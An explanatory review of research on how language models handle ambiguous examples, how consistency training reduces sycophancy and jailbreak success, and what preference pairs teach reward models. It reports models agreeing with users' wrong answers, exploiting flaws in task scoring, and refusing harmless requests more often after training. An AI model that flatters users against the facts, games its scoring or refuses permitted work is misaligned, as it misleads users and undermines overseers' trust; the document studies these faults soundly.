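Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa et al., 2022) introduces AmbiBench, a benchmark that tests what happens when such examples fit two tasks. For instance, "The researcher is in the museum" has a human subject and an indoor location, and its label, X or Y, could depend on either.

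It shouldn't take many examples to decide between two features. Suppose both features vary at random, and the learner knows that one of them determines the label but not which label goes with which value. After the first example, two rules are still possible, one for each feature. Each further example has an even chance of ruling one out, which happens when exactly one feature differs from its value in the first example. An ideal learner therefore needs three examples on average, and after five there is only a 1 in 16 chance that both rules still fit.

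In prompts with up to 20 examples, people and models both did far worse than the ideal learner, though OpenAI's text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback, did significantly better than people recruited online. With a clear instruction and just two examples, people did better than the models and were perfect on five of the six tasks. The best models came close, but the rest did poorly, including a version of GPT-3 of similar size without the feedback training. The human participants may have lost concentration over 20 examples, so the first result doesn't show that people are generally worse at this.

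Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, compared examples and instructions using real datasets. Their prompts contained 16 examples that fitted two rules, such as "the second sentence follows from the first" and "the text comes from a government document". They tried to steer the model towards one rule in four ways: with meaningful label words, with an instruction, with a one-line explanation after each example, or by replacing eight of the examples with distinguishing ones. The table shows how often (in per cent) text-davinci-002 followed the less usual rule on inference items where the two rules disagreed.

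| Intended feature | No help | Label words | Instruction | Explanations | Eight distinguishing examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government text or fiction | 28.7 | 95.5 | 70.7 | 76.4 | 66.0 |
| Length of the second sentence | 27.3 | 22.8 | 34.1 | 53.8 | 40.1 |
| Negation in the second sentence | 34.7 | 33.8 | 63.4 | 43.8 | 35.4 |
| Word overlap | 39.2 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 42.3 | 51.9 |

One distinguishing example is logically enough to rule out the usual reading, but in practice eight often weren't. For negation, they had almost no effect, while a plain instruction raised the figure by nearly 29 points. The reverse was true for word overlap, perhaps because overlap is harder to describe. The model had a strong prior about what the task was, and neither method reliably overcame it. The original GPT-3, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, hardly responded to them, and distinguishing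 examples worked much better on it.

These experiments used models from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. A more lasting result may be that models can learn to resolve ambiguity. The AmbiBench researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on 272 prompts, each containing 4 to 20 examples, from four of their tasks. When tested on the other two tasks, it caught up with text-davinci-002. Fine-tuning on similar prompts in which only one feature varied brought no improvement, so the gain came from practice at working out which of two varying features mattered, rather than from practice with the format.

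Training can also weaken a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on translation and on turning questions into database queries or other formal commands, with up to five solved examples in each prompt. When the examples were random, the models learned to disregard them, and gained little even from a prompt that contained a close match to the test item. When the examples were the closest matches available, the models tended to do worse on items without a close match and to copy answers from the prompt more often, whether or not they were relevant. Mixing the two kinds of prompt, and adding some with one related example among unrelated ones, largely avoided both problems.

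That study contrasts related examples with unrelated ones, and its prompts weren't ambiguous between two rules, so it bears only indirectly on distinguishing examples. But it suggests that a developer who plans to correct a model through examples in its prompt should check that fine-tuning hasn't taught the model to ignore them.

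## Can paired prompts teach a model to ignore a cue?

When a user remarks that the capital of Australia must be Sydney, language models often agree, a habit that researchers call *sycophancy*. *Consistency training* tries to remove it with invariance pairs, by training a model to respond to a prompt containing a cue as it does to the same prompt without it. In this example, the simplest version works as follows:

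1. The developer writes a clean prompt, "What is the capital of Australia?", and a cued one, "I think it's Sydney. What is the capital of Australia?"
2. The model answers the clean prompt, say with "The capital is Canberra", and the developer saves that answer.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model to give the saved answer to the cued prompt. The loss is low when the model assigns a high probability to each word of it.

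The developer repeats this with many questions and many wordings of the remark. The model supplies its own answers, so nobody has to write or check them. Chua and co-authors introduced this output version in 2024.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, added a version that works on the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes for each token at each layer. Its loss is the average of

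‖**h**(cued) − **h**₀(clean)‖²

over all layers and over the tokens that both prompts end with. Here **h** is the activation on the cued prompt and **h**₀ is the original model's activation for the same token on the clean prompt, which stays fixed during training. If an activation had only two numbers, (0.7, 0.6) with the remark and (1.0, 0.2) without it, the squared distance would be 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25.

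In the example, the shared ending is the whole question. The model processes text from left to right, so a remark placed before the question can change the activations at every word of the question. If the remark came after the question instead, the shared ending might be just the marker that closes the prompt, and the loss would cover almost no tokens.

A simpler experiment had suggested that matching activations would help. Irpan and colleagues ran Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, on cued prompts and overwrote its activations with those from the clean prompts. The model then avoided the user's wrong answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Overwriting the activations in only one layer gave 65%, so they trained on all the layers.

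Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) describe two newer versions in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. One matches attention, the weights that parts of the model called attention heads give to earlier tokens. It trains each head to spread these weights over the question in the same way with and without the cue.

The other, rate matching, uses reinforcement learning. It samples many answers to both prompts and compares how often the model gives the cued answer. If that rate is *p* with the cue and *q* without it, each answer to the cued prompt earns

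−(*p* − *q*)(*y* − *p*),

where *y* is 1 if the answer is the cued one and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model says "Sydney" 60% of the time with the remark and 10% without it. Each "Sydney" then earns −0.2 and any other answer earns 0.3, so training makes "Sydney" less common. When the two rates are equal, every answer earns zero.

### Wrong guesses on Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues trained five Google models on questions to which a user had added a wrong guess, then tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of questions on which the model chose the user's wrong answer, followed by its accuracy when there was no guess.

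| Model | Before training | Output version | Activation version | Preference training | Older answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 51.1 / 61.0 | 38.3 / 61.6 | 36.0 / 58.6 | 28.0 / 60.9 | 38.2 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.6 / 76.9 | 20.0 / 78.7 | 17.6 / 77.7 | 28.1 / 77.2 | 29.7 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 37.9 / 65.9 | 26.0 / 66.0 | 26.7 / 66.5 | 33.9 / 65.3 | 36.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 32.2 / 81.4 | 20.5 / 82.3 | 19.9 / 83.3 | 27.5 / 82.9 | 27.0 / 79.7 |
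| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.0 / 90.3 | 10.8 / 89.1 | 13.3 / 87.8 | 27.0 / 89.6 | 18.6 / 66.4 |

Both versions of consistency training reduced agreement with users' wrong guesses by roughly 10 to 15 points on the Gemma models, usually without lowering accuracy. Gemini agreed much less to begin with and improved by three points at most. Some of the remaining agreement isn't sycophancy, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the user independently.

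The preference training used the same pairs. For each cued prompt, it treated the model's answer to the clean prompt as the better response and the model's original answer as the worse one. This gave the best result on the smallest model but nearly doubled agreement on Gemini.

The last column shows results for ordinary fine-tuning on answers that an older model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, wrote for the same purpose. This training cut Gemini's accuracy by 24 points and made agreement slightly worse.

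Irpan and colleagues use this comparison to argue that a fixed set of target answers goes stale in two ways. The answers may come from a weaker model, whose mistakes the new model then learns, and they may follow guidelines that the developer has since changed. For example, if a company used to want its model to refuse medical questions but now wants careful answers, training on the stored refusals would reinforce the old policy until someone rewrote them. Consistency training instead generates new targets from the current model.

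The evidence for the first problem is mixed. GPT-3.5-Turbo was far weaker than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and older answers from the previous generation of Google models sometimes worked better than fresh ones in experiments on jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are prompts that wrap a harmful request in role-play or other text to get around a refusal. Consistency training made them succeed less often. The output version reduced their success more than the activation version, but it also made models refuse harmless requests more often. The second problem follows from how fine-tuning works, and no experiment tested it by changing a guideline. The remedy also depends on the model already following the new guideline when there is no cue.

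### When the model's own answer is the problem

Consistency training can only spread behaviour that the model already shows on clean prompts. For jailbreaks, Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only prompts where the model refused the plain request. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) examines what happens when a model has a fault before the training begins.

The researchers fine-tuned open models to have one of four faults. For sycophancy, for example, they trained on conversations in which a user gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. The researchers next applied consistency training and measured the fault again. The table shows the average change over 20 runs, in percentage points, so a negative number is an improvement.

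| Fault | Output version | Activation version |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting flaws in how a task is scored | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Giving harmful advice on many subjects after training on one | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Relying on a spurious feature of restaurant reviews | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Confirming a user's wrong answer | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The changes in the first two rows and the 18.8-point rise in the last row were statistically clear. The other three changes could be due to chance.

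Africa and Mani attribute the difference from earlier results to how the models behaved before consistency training. Irpan and colleagues' models usually gave good answers to clean prompts. The sycophantic models had often learned to open with praise and agreement whatever the prompt, so their clean answers already contained the fault, and training copied it to the cued prompts. Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens faults that appear in the same form every time and weakens erratic ones. Consistent with this, the sycophantic answers followed a rigid template, while the attempts to exploit scoring varied a lot, but they didn't test the idea directly by varying how regular a fault was.

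The same study also tested five methods that use no paired prompts and instead have a model choose among, revise or score its own answers. With these methods too, sycophancy rose more often than it fell. Across the methods, it rose by about 20 points in Llama models without instruction tuning and hardly changed in the instruction-tuned versions. A developer would therefore do better to reduce sycophancy by other means first.

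### Correct guesses lose their influence too

Irpan and colleagues trained and tested their models only on wrong guesses. Ignoring the user's guess and always rejecting it fit such data almost equally well. A test with only wrong guesses doesn't distinguish these two habits or show whether a model still benefits from a correct guess. Users are sometimes right, so a developer may want *selectivity*, which means resisting a cue when it is wrong while still using it when it is right.

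If a cue contains no valid evidence, a model has to rely on what it already knows to decide when to follow it. "I think it's Sydney" and "I think it's Canberra" are worded alike, for example. Suppose a model asked for Australia's capital gives Sydney a probability of 50%, Canberra 45%, Melbourne 4% and Perth 1%. Without a suggestion from the user, it will answer "Sydney". A user who suggests Canberra could reasonably change that answer, but a user who suggests Perth shouldn't.

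Gupta and colleagues tested for this after training Gemma-2-2B-it and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with all four versions of consistency training. They used the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions each time, with a suggested answer before each question that was correct in 239 cases. They wrote down most of their predictions before running the experiments, and 14 of the 27 they scored came true.

All four methods reduced agreement with wrong suggestions. Before training, Gemma switched to a wrong suggested answer on 49.0% of the test questions it could answer unaided. After training, this fell to between 9.1% (rate matching) and 25.7% (attention). Llama's figure fell from 55.5% to between 4.2% (rate matching) and 35.0% (output). The training transferred less well to five other kinds of cue, such as an argument for a wrong option or solved examples with wrong answers. The output method had no overall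 effect on how Llama responded to those cues.

The pairs don't account for all of this improvement. When Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma on its own answers to clean prompts, with no cue in the training data, it improved two thirds as much as it had with the output version. But the same control made Llama slightly more likely to follow suggestions.

The test of selectivity used questions that a model answered wrongly both before and after training, with either the correct answer or a different wrong answer added as a suggestion. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model gave the suggested answer before and after training.

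| Method | Gemma, correct | Gemma, wrong | Llama, correct | Llama, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 62 → 6 | 57 → 5 | 63 → 24 | 57 → 17 |
| Activation | 66 → 9 | 58 → 4 | 66 → 18 | 57 → 15 |
| Attention | 66 → 12 | 59 → 8 | 66 → 21 | 56 → 17 |
| Rate matching | 61 → 11 | 56 → 4 | 58 → 5 | 56 → 5 |

Consistency training reduced the influence of correct suggestions about as much as that of wrong ones. Before training, the models had followed correct suggestions only slightly more often than wrong ones, and training mostly failed to make them more selective. Gemma with rate matching was a partial exception. After training, it rarely followed either kind of suggestion, but its odds of following a correct one relative to a wrong one were higher than before.

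According to Gupta and colleagues, Tang and Khanna found a similar drawback in two much larger reasoning models, with 32 billion parameters each. After training with targets equivalent to those in the output version, the models agreed less with users who suggested the correct answer.

### Why the training has this effect

The saved answer is the same whether or not the user is right. For the question about Australia, there are four main cases:

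| Model's own answer | User's guess | Target answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Sydney | Canberra | Resist a wrong guess |
| Canberra | Canberra | Canberra | Nothing about the guess |
| Sydney | Canberra | Sydney | Resist a correct guess |
| Sydney | Perth | Sydney | Resist a wrong guess, and keep the mistake |

The target never moves towards the guess, so a model that ignores every guess fits all four rows perfectly. The third row is common for models that make many mistakes. Of the 239 training questions with a correct suggestion, Gemma's own answer differed from the suggestion on 144 and Llama's on 114. The other three methods use different targets, but a model can satisfy each method completely by ignoring the cue.

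The training suggestions were also right only 20% of the time, less than the 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. Ignoring the user's opinion was therefore sensible in this data, but it would make a model less accurate if its users often know the answer.

Gupta and colleagues tried two kinds of target that took the cue's correctness into account. The first treats the suggestion as evidence from somebody who is right with probability *r*. With four options, it multiplies the model's probability for the suggested option by *r* and each of the other probabilities by (1 − *r*)/3, then rescales them all to sum to 1. With *r* = 0.8 and the probabilities above, suggesting Canberra raises its probability from 45% to 91%, while suggesting Perth raises its probability from 1% to only 11%. The training target is an answer sampled from these new probabilities.

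The second kind uses the answer key. It keeps the model's own answer if that was correct, replaces a wrong answer with the user's suggestion if the suggestion was correct, and drops the question if neither was. In the table of cases, the third target becomes "Canberra" and the fourth row is dropped.

Neither made the models selective by the researchers' standard, which required the influence of correct suggestions to fall by at most half as much as the influence of wrong ones. The table shows both drops for Gemma in percentage points, averaged over suggestions at four positions in the prompt.

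| Targets for the output version | Drop for correct suggestions | Drop for wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own answers | 38.4 | 30.4 |
| Suggestion as evidence, *r* = 0.8 | 27.6 | 19.1 |
| Answer key | 24.3 | 22.9 |

With both alternatives, correct suggestions kept more of their influence, but so did wrong ones. On Llama, neither alternative clearly reduced agreement with wrong suggestions.

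It's somewhat surprising that the answer key didn't help more. The balance of examples may be one reason. Gemma's own answers were 45% correct, so about 450 of the remaining questions taught it to resist a wrong suggestion and 144 taught it to accept a correct one. Nothing in the prompt separated the two groups, so the model had to rely on its own knowledge, and a model with two billion parameters may know too little to learn the difference from so few examples. When the suggestion came before the options, the answer-key model became somewhat better at telling the two apart, following 21% of correct suggestions and 11% of wrong ones.

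### The effect depends on where the cue is

Every suggestion in the training data came before the question. Gupta and colleagues also tried placing the suggestion just before the answer options, just after them, or at the very end of the prompt. The table shows the percentage by which each method reduced the original model's agreement with wrong suggestions. A negative number means the trained model agreed with them more than the original did.

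| Model and method | Before the question | Before the options | After the options | End of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, output | 95.1 | 88.5 | 40.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemma, activation | 92.0 | 79.1 | 12.7 | 9.3 |
| Gemma, attention | 91.2 | 78.4 | 6.4 | 2.5 |
| Gemma, rate matching | 92.4 | 91.8 | 54.2 | 38.2 |
| Llama, output | 72.0 | 45.5 | −15.2 | −20.7 |
| Llama, activation | 92.5 | 69.8 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
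| Llama, attention | 92.0 | 66.5 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Llama, rate matching | 97.3 | 92.3 | 74.7 | 61.5 |

Training with the activation or attention version had little effect when the user wrote a suggestion such as "I think it's B" after the options. When the researchers compared only suggestions that Llama had originally followed at similar rates, the activation version removed 82% of the agreement with suggestions before the options and 17% with those after them. The difference therefore isn't explained by suggestions near the end being more persuasive to begin with, although they are. New wordings made little difference as long as the suggestion came early.

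Rate matching on Llama gave the most robust result. On Gemma, its apparent advantage came mostly from the model's tendency to answer "D", which it did for 54% of test questions without a cue. A model that always answers "D" seems to resist every suggestion of another letter. After correcting for this tendency, rate matching removed only 18% of the agreement just after the options and 10% at the end.

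An invariance pair removes dependence only on what the editor changed, and here the editor had changed the prompt in only one place. Training with suggestions at all four positions helped. The output version then removed 93% of Gemma's agreement with suggestions at the end of the prompt and 55% of Llama's. But on Llama, the reduction for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%, and on both models correct suggestions lost even more influence than before.

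### The same attention heads still carry the cue

Gupta and colleagues also looked for the change inside the models. Earlier work had identified a few attention heads through which a suggestion influences the answer. Some attend to the suggested letter, and others pass its effect on to the model's output. If consistency training had removed this pathway, the remaining errors would have to come from elsewhere.

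To check, the researchers took prompts on which a trained model still followed a wrong suggestion and replaced the activations of these heads with their values from the clean prompt. This corrected between 60% and 91% of the errors, depending on the model and method, about the same share as in the original models. Replacing the activations of randomly chosen heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%. The suggestion can still affect the answer through these heads, but training seems to have weakened that effect.

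For the activation and attention versions, much of the change is in earlier layers. Copying the attention weights from one block of those layers into the original model reproduced between 49% and 73% of the trained model's corrections, while copying the layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. The output version gave similar results on Gemma, but on Llama, copying the later layers reproduced a quarter of its corrections.

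Irpan and colleagues had concluded that the output and activation versions teach different solutions, because output training made the activations on the two prompts *less* alike and activation training barely lowered the output loss. That conclusion can be true even if the same heads carry the cue after either kind of training, since the two methods can still change the model's activations in different ways.

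If those heads remain in use, later training might restore the old behaviour. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless instruction data for 125 steps, and agreement with wrong suggestions rose in all of them. In the Llama trained with the activation version of consistency training, it rose from 23.6% to 43.4%. But it also rose in the original Llama, from 55.5% to 69.9%, so the fine-tuning seems to increase agreement whether or not a model has had consistency training.

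All of these results come from two small models that answered with a single letter, without reasoning first. Rate matching and the output version were meant for models that reason before answering, and might work better on them.

### Rewarding correct answers under right and wrong cues

In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) changed both the data and the objective. They gave Qwen3 models two-option questions, each with a claim such as "90% of people choose A", which was right in exactly half of the training prompts. They used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers, so the models earned no reward for repeating their own mistakes.

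They also trained a model with claims that were always wrong. The share of its answers that stayed the same when they added a wrong claim rose from 63.6% to 84.2%. When they added a correct claim, the share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%, because the model had learned to go against the majority. A test with only wrong claims would not reveal this habit.

A correct answer earned 1 point. When the claim was wrong, the model also gained *γ*₁ for the correct answer and lost *γ*₁ for following the claim. When the claim was right, a wrong answer lost *γ*₂ and a correct one brought no bonus. Wang and colleagues argue that the best policy under these rewards is to ignore the claim, but that is true only for certain values of *γ*₁ and *γ*₂. If the model has no information about which of the two options is correct, following the claim earns (1 − *γ*₁)/2 on average and going against it earns (1 + *γ*₁ − *γ*₂)/2.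 These are equal only if *γ*₂ is twice *γ*₁. If *γ*₂ is smaller, the model earns more by contradicting the claim.

The table shows the accuracy of Qwen3-4B in per cent. The test questions came from subjects that weren't in the training data.

| Questions | No claim | Correct claim | Wrong claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, before training | 77.0 | 83.8 | 70.1 |
| Test, after training | 84.4 | 91.9 | 83.3 |
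| Validation, before training | 66.2 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| Validation, after training | 80.8 | 78.3 | 68.7 |

The evidence that the training improved accuracy under both kinds of claim is stronger than the evidence that it taught the model which claims to trust. The trained model seemed selective on the test questions, where a correct claim still raised its accuracy by more than seven points and a wrong one lowered it by about one. But on the validation questions, even a correct claim lowered accuracy slightly, and a wrong one lowered it by 12 points. The two sets are also small, with 432 and 246 questions.

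Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, aimed to make models selective about which arguments they accept. They had two language models debate trivia questions and generated several possible replies at each turn. A reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for every correct answer later in the conversations that followed from it. Two replies to the same message with different scores made a preference pair. The researchers used equal numbers of pairs in which the higher-scoring reply resisted a wrong argument and pairs in which it accepted a right one.

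They compared this with training on only one kind of pair. For one test, they asked Llama-3.1-70B a trivia question, replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?", and then asked for a final answer.

| Training | First answer correct (%) | Final answer correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Only accepting | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Only resisting | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Both | 73.2 | 73.4 |

The model trained only to resist persuasion almost never changed its answers, but its first answers were much worse on average and varied widely between training runs. On conversations with equal numbers of right and wrong arguments, balanced training raised average accuracy across three models from 48.9% to 63.9%. The model trained only to resist did poorly on these conversations because it also rejected the right arguments. The conversations came from the same procedure as the training data, so the results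 may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

The balanced models tended to change their answer when they had given the new answer a high probability and their current one a low probability. The Canberra and Perth example requires this kind of selectivity. How confident the other speaker sounded mattered less.

It isn't clear how much of the success came from the balanced data and how much from learning by comparison. Gupta and colleagues cite a benchmark by Yang and Yeung in which preference training taught a model when to accept persuasion but supervised training on the same targets didn't. Gupta and colleagues' own supervised training on answer-key targets also failed, which would fit this result, though the models and tasks differ.

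### Averaging over edited prompts instead of training

A developer who knows the cue can also correct for it when the model is in use, without changing its weights. Suppose a model grading a maths solution gives a 90% probability that the solution is correct if the user says it's right, 60% if the user is unsure, and 30% if the user thinks it's wrong. Matton and colleagues run the model on all three versions of the prompt and average the results, which gives 60% whichever opinion the user expressed.

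They tested this on six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. Their main measure was the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. In the test prompts, the user's opinion was usually misleading. Without fine-tuning, the models scored 0.113, so they mostly followed the user. Averaging raised the score to 0.609.

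Deleting the user's opinion worked about as well, at 0.619. Consistency training tries to teach a model to answer as it would after such a deletion, so the training may be unnecessary where a program can find and remove the remark. But averaging produced more accurate probabilities. The typical gap between a stated probability and the actual frequency of correct solutions was 0.15, compared with 0.36 after deletion.

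The researchers also fine-tuned models on data in which the user's opinion nearly always went with the same verdict, then reversed the relation in the test. When training covered both the prompts and the verdicts, the plain models scored 0.062, and averaging raised this to 0.700, slightly above the 0.688 of models trained on balanced data. When training covered only the verdicts, averaging reached 0.676 and balanced data 0.791.

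Matton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an equal average or any other fixed weighting ranks the solutions as well as the ideal predictor that ignores the opinion, but its probabilities can be wrong. The ideal weights depend on how often each opinion accompanied similar content in the training data. The researchers estimate these weights from the probability that the model assigns to each edited text. Using the estimated weights raised the score from 0.700 to 0.745 for models trained on prompts and verdicts, but lowered it for models trained only on verdicts, whose text probabilities didn't reflect the new data.

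Averaging requires the developer to know the cue and its possible values in advance, and here it takes three runs of the model per prediction instead of one. It also prevents the model from using the cue selectively, so a user who has spotted a real mistake in the solution affects the grade no more than one who is guessing.

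## What do pairs of better and worse answers teach a model to value?

A preference pair records that one answer is better than another, but not why. Most reward models turn such records into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If answers A and B have scores *s*(A) and *s*(B), the probability that A is the better one is

P(A beats B) = σ(*s*(A) − *s*(B)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

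The probability that the model gives to one answer being preferred over another depends only on the difference between their scores. Scores of 2 and 1 give the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Training minimises −log σ(*s*(better) − *s*(worse)), where *s* is an answer's score and σ is the logistic function. This loss is small when the model gives the recorded preference a high probability.

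Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, *s* = **w**·**x**. Differentiating the loss shows that one training step changes the weights by

*η*(1 − *p*)(**x**(better) − **x**(worse)),

where *η* is the step size and *p* is the probability that the model currently gives to the recorded preference. The update is proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. If both answers are equally polite, the difference in politeness is zero, and its weight doesn't change.

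Now start from zero weights, so that *p* is 1/2, and take one step with *η* = 1. The features are quality and length.

| Better answer compared with the worse one | Difference (quality, length) | New weights (quality, length) |
|---|---|---|
| One unit better, same length | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| One unit better, one unit longer | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| One unit better, three units longer | (1, 3) | (0.5, 1.5) |

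In the second case, length gets as much weight as quality, although nobody asked for long answers, so the model will prefer an answer that is one unit worse and two units longer. In the third case, length gets three times the weight of quality because the answers differ more in length.

Length does no lasting harm if it varies at random. When the better answer is longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, the two updates to its weight cancel out. But a feature that gets no update keeps whatever weight it already had. A reward model built from a pretrained language model may favour long answers from the start, and pairs of equal length won't cure it. (In a neural network, features also share parameters, so an update to one can affect another.)

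### Revising an answer instead of choosing between two

Developers often sample two answers to a prompt and ask a judge, usually another language model, to pick the better one. The two answers can differ in many ways unrelated to the judge's choice. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, propose a method called CLAIR that produces pairs of more similar answers. The model in training writes an answer, and a stronger model revises it to be clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the better answer and the original the worse one. In one example, the stronger model kept the outline of an answer about Paris restaurants but corrected the number of restaurants from two to three.

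They used 32,000 prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4-turbo as reviser and judge, and compared CLAIR with three other kinds of pair. In on-policy pairs, the judge chose between two of Llama's own answers, and in off-policy pairs, between two answers from other models. In stronger preferred pairs, GPT-4-turbo wrote a fresh answer, which always counted as better than Llama's. The two answers in a CLAIR pair shared 43% of their distinct tokens on average, so the revisions generally changed much more than a single word. The overlap was 39% for on-policy pairs, 18% for off-policy pairs and 24% for stronger preferred pairs.

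The training used no separate reward model. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the language model itself supplies the score,

*r*(*y*) = *β* log(*π*(*y*)/*π*₀(*y*)),

where *π*(*y*) is the probability that the model now gives to answer *y*, *π*₀(*y*) is the probability before training, and *β* is a constant. DPO puts these scores into the Bradley-Terry loss. That loss depends only on the difference, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less probable, provided the worse one falls further.

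The companion objective, Anchored Preference Optimization (APO), also specifies which way each answer's score should move. One version, APO-zero, minimises σ(*r*(worse)) − σ(*r*(better)), which raises the better answer's probability and lowers the worse one's. It suits pairs whose better answer is better than what the model normally writes. APO-down suits pairs where even the better answer is worse than what the model normally writes. It minimises σ(*r*(better)) − σ(*r*(better) − *r*(worse)), which lowers both probabilities but lowers the worse answer's more.

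The table shows the change in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of hard questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45% on this set. The last column shows the change in win rate on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges open-ended answers.

| Pairs | DPO | APO-down | APO-zero | APO-zero, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | +0.55 | −1.05 | +7.65 | +5.08 |
| On-policy judge | +4.00 | +3.65 | +4.65 | +5.51 |
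| Off-policy judge | +1.10 | +2.70 | +0.80 | −2.42 |
| Stronger preferred | −5.00 | −6.50 | −1.70 | +0.89 |

Comparing CLAIR with stronger preferred best shows the value of close pairs, since GPT-4-turbo wrote the better answer in both. CLAIR did better with all three objectives, by more than nine points with APO-zero. The evidence that CLAIR is better than ordinary judged on-policy pairs is weaker. With DPO, on-policy pairs beat CLAIR, and they also did slightly better on AlpacaEval. The MixEval-Hard figures are for the best of 18 checkpoints. On a second set of questions, CLAIR's lead over on-policy pairs with APO-zero shrank from three points to 0.6.

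Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combined closeness and quality in one ratio. They mapped the difference between two answers' reward-model scores to a fixed range, then divided it by how much the answers differed in wording and probability. Across training sets, this ratio correlated at 0.59 with the gain on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.43 for the score difference alone.

### Learning from two weak answers

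If only the difference matters, neither answer has to be good. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* using the number of bold section headings in an answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally averaged 5.9 per answer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
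| Pairs with 3 headings each | 6.1 |

No answer in the training pairs had more than three headings, yet the model turned nearly every word into a heading. The linear scorer shows why this can happen. When an answer with three headings is preferred to one with two, the scorer gives headings a positive weight. Its score then rises with every heading added, and the pairs don't show how many are too many.

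Geng and colleagues then used the same idea to improve an eight-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters wrote all the preferred answers and one with 1.5 billion wrote all the rejected ones, with no judge comparing them. Training on these pairs raised the model's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, slightly above the 63.0 it reached with the original Tülu 3 pairs, which relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.5.

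They also prove a version of this for a linear classifier. They represent the ideal classifier, the student and the two teachers as directions. If one teacher has a component of 0.3 along the ideal direction and the other has 0.1, subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.2 in the ideal direction, even if both teachers are poor. The subtraction also leaves the errors that the teachers don't share. These errors do harm if they line up with the student's own, which is unlikely for random errors in a space with many dimensions, but two language models' errors may not be random.

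Studies disagree about how good the preferred answer needs to be. Geng and colleagues found that improving it brought little once its author was about as capable as the model in training, while widening the quality gap between the two answers helped until the gap reached about half a point on a five-point scale. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found almost the opposite. Better preferred answers raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 7 to 9 points when the gap was roughly constant, but a wider gap added only about one point when the preferred answers stayed the same.

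Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of benchmark, since the same improvement in preferred answers added only 0.7 to 2.8 points on school maths problems. Some gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers is clearly necessary. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, reports that the models writing the answers had become "universally too good", which left too little contrast within pairs. The developers made the rejected answers worse, and the resulting pairs outperformed their older data.

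Pan and colleagues also derive what DPO would learn if training reached its optimum. With preferred and rejected answers drawn independently, the trained model's probability for an answer *y* is proportional to

*π*₀(*y*) × (*π*₊(*y*)/*π*₋(*y*))^(1/*β*),

where *π*₊ and *π*₋ are the probabilities of *y* among the preferred and the rejected answers. Nothing in this formula refers to quality. If two answers are equally likely at first, and one is twice as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones while the other is equally common in both, the first ends up 2^(1/*β*) times as likely as the second. Developers often set *β* to 0.1 or less, which would make that factor at least 1,024, though real training stops far short of the optimum.

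### When the pairs compare two authors

In pairs like those of Geng and colleagues, one model writes every preferred answer and another every rejected one. Any habit that distinguishes the two models then predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate by how much. If a feature appears in a share *p*₊ of the preferred author's answers and *p*₋ of the other's, somebody who sees only that feature can pick out the preferred answer with probability

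1/2 + |*p*₊ − *p*₋|/2.

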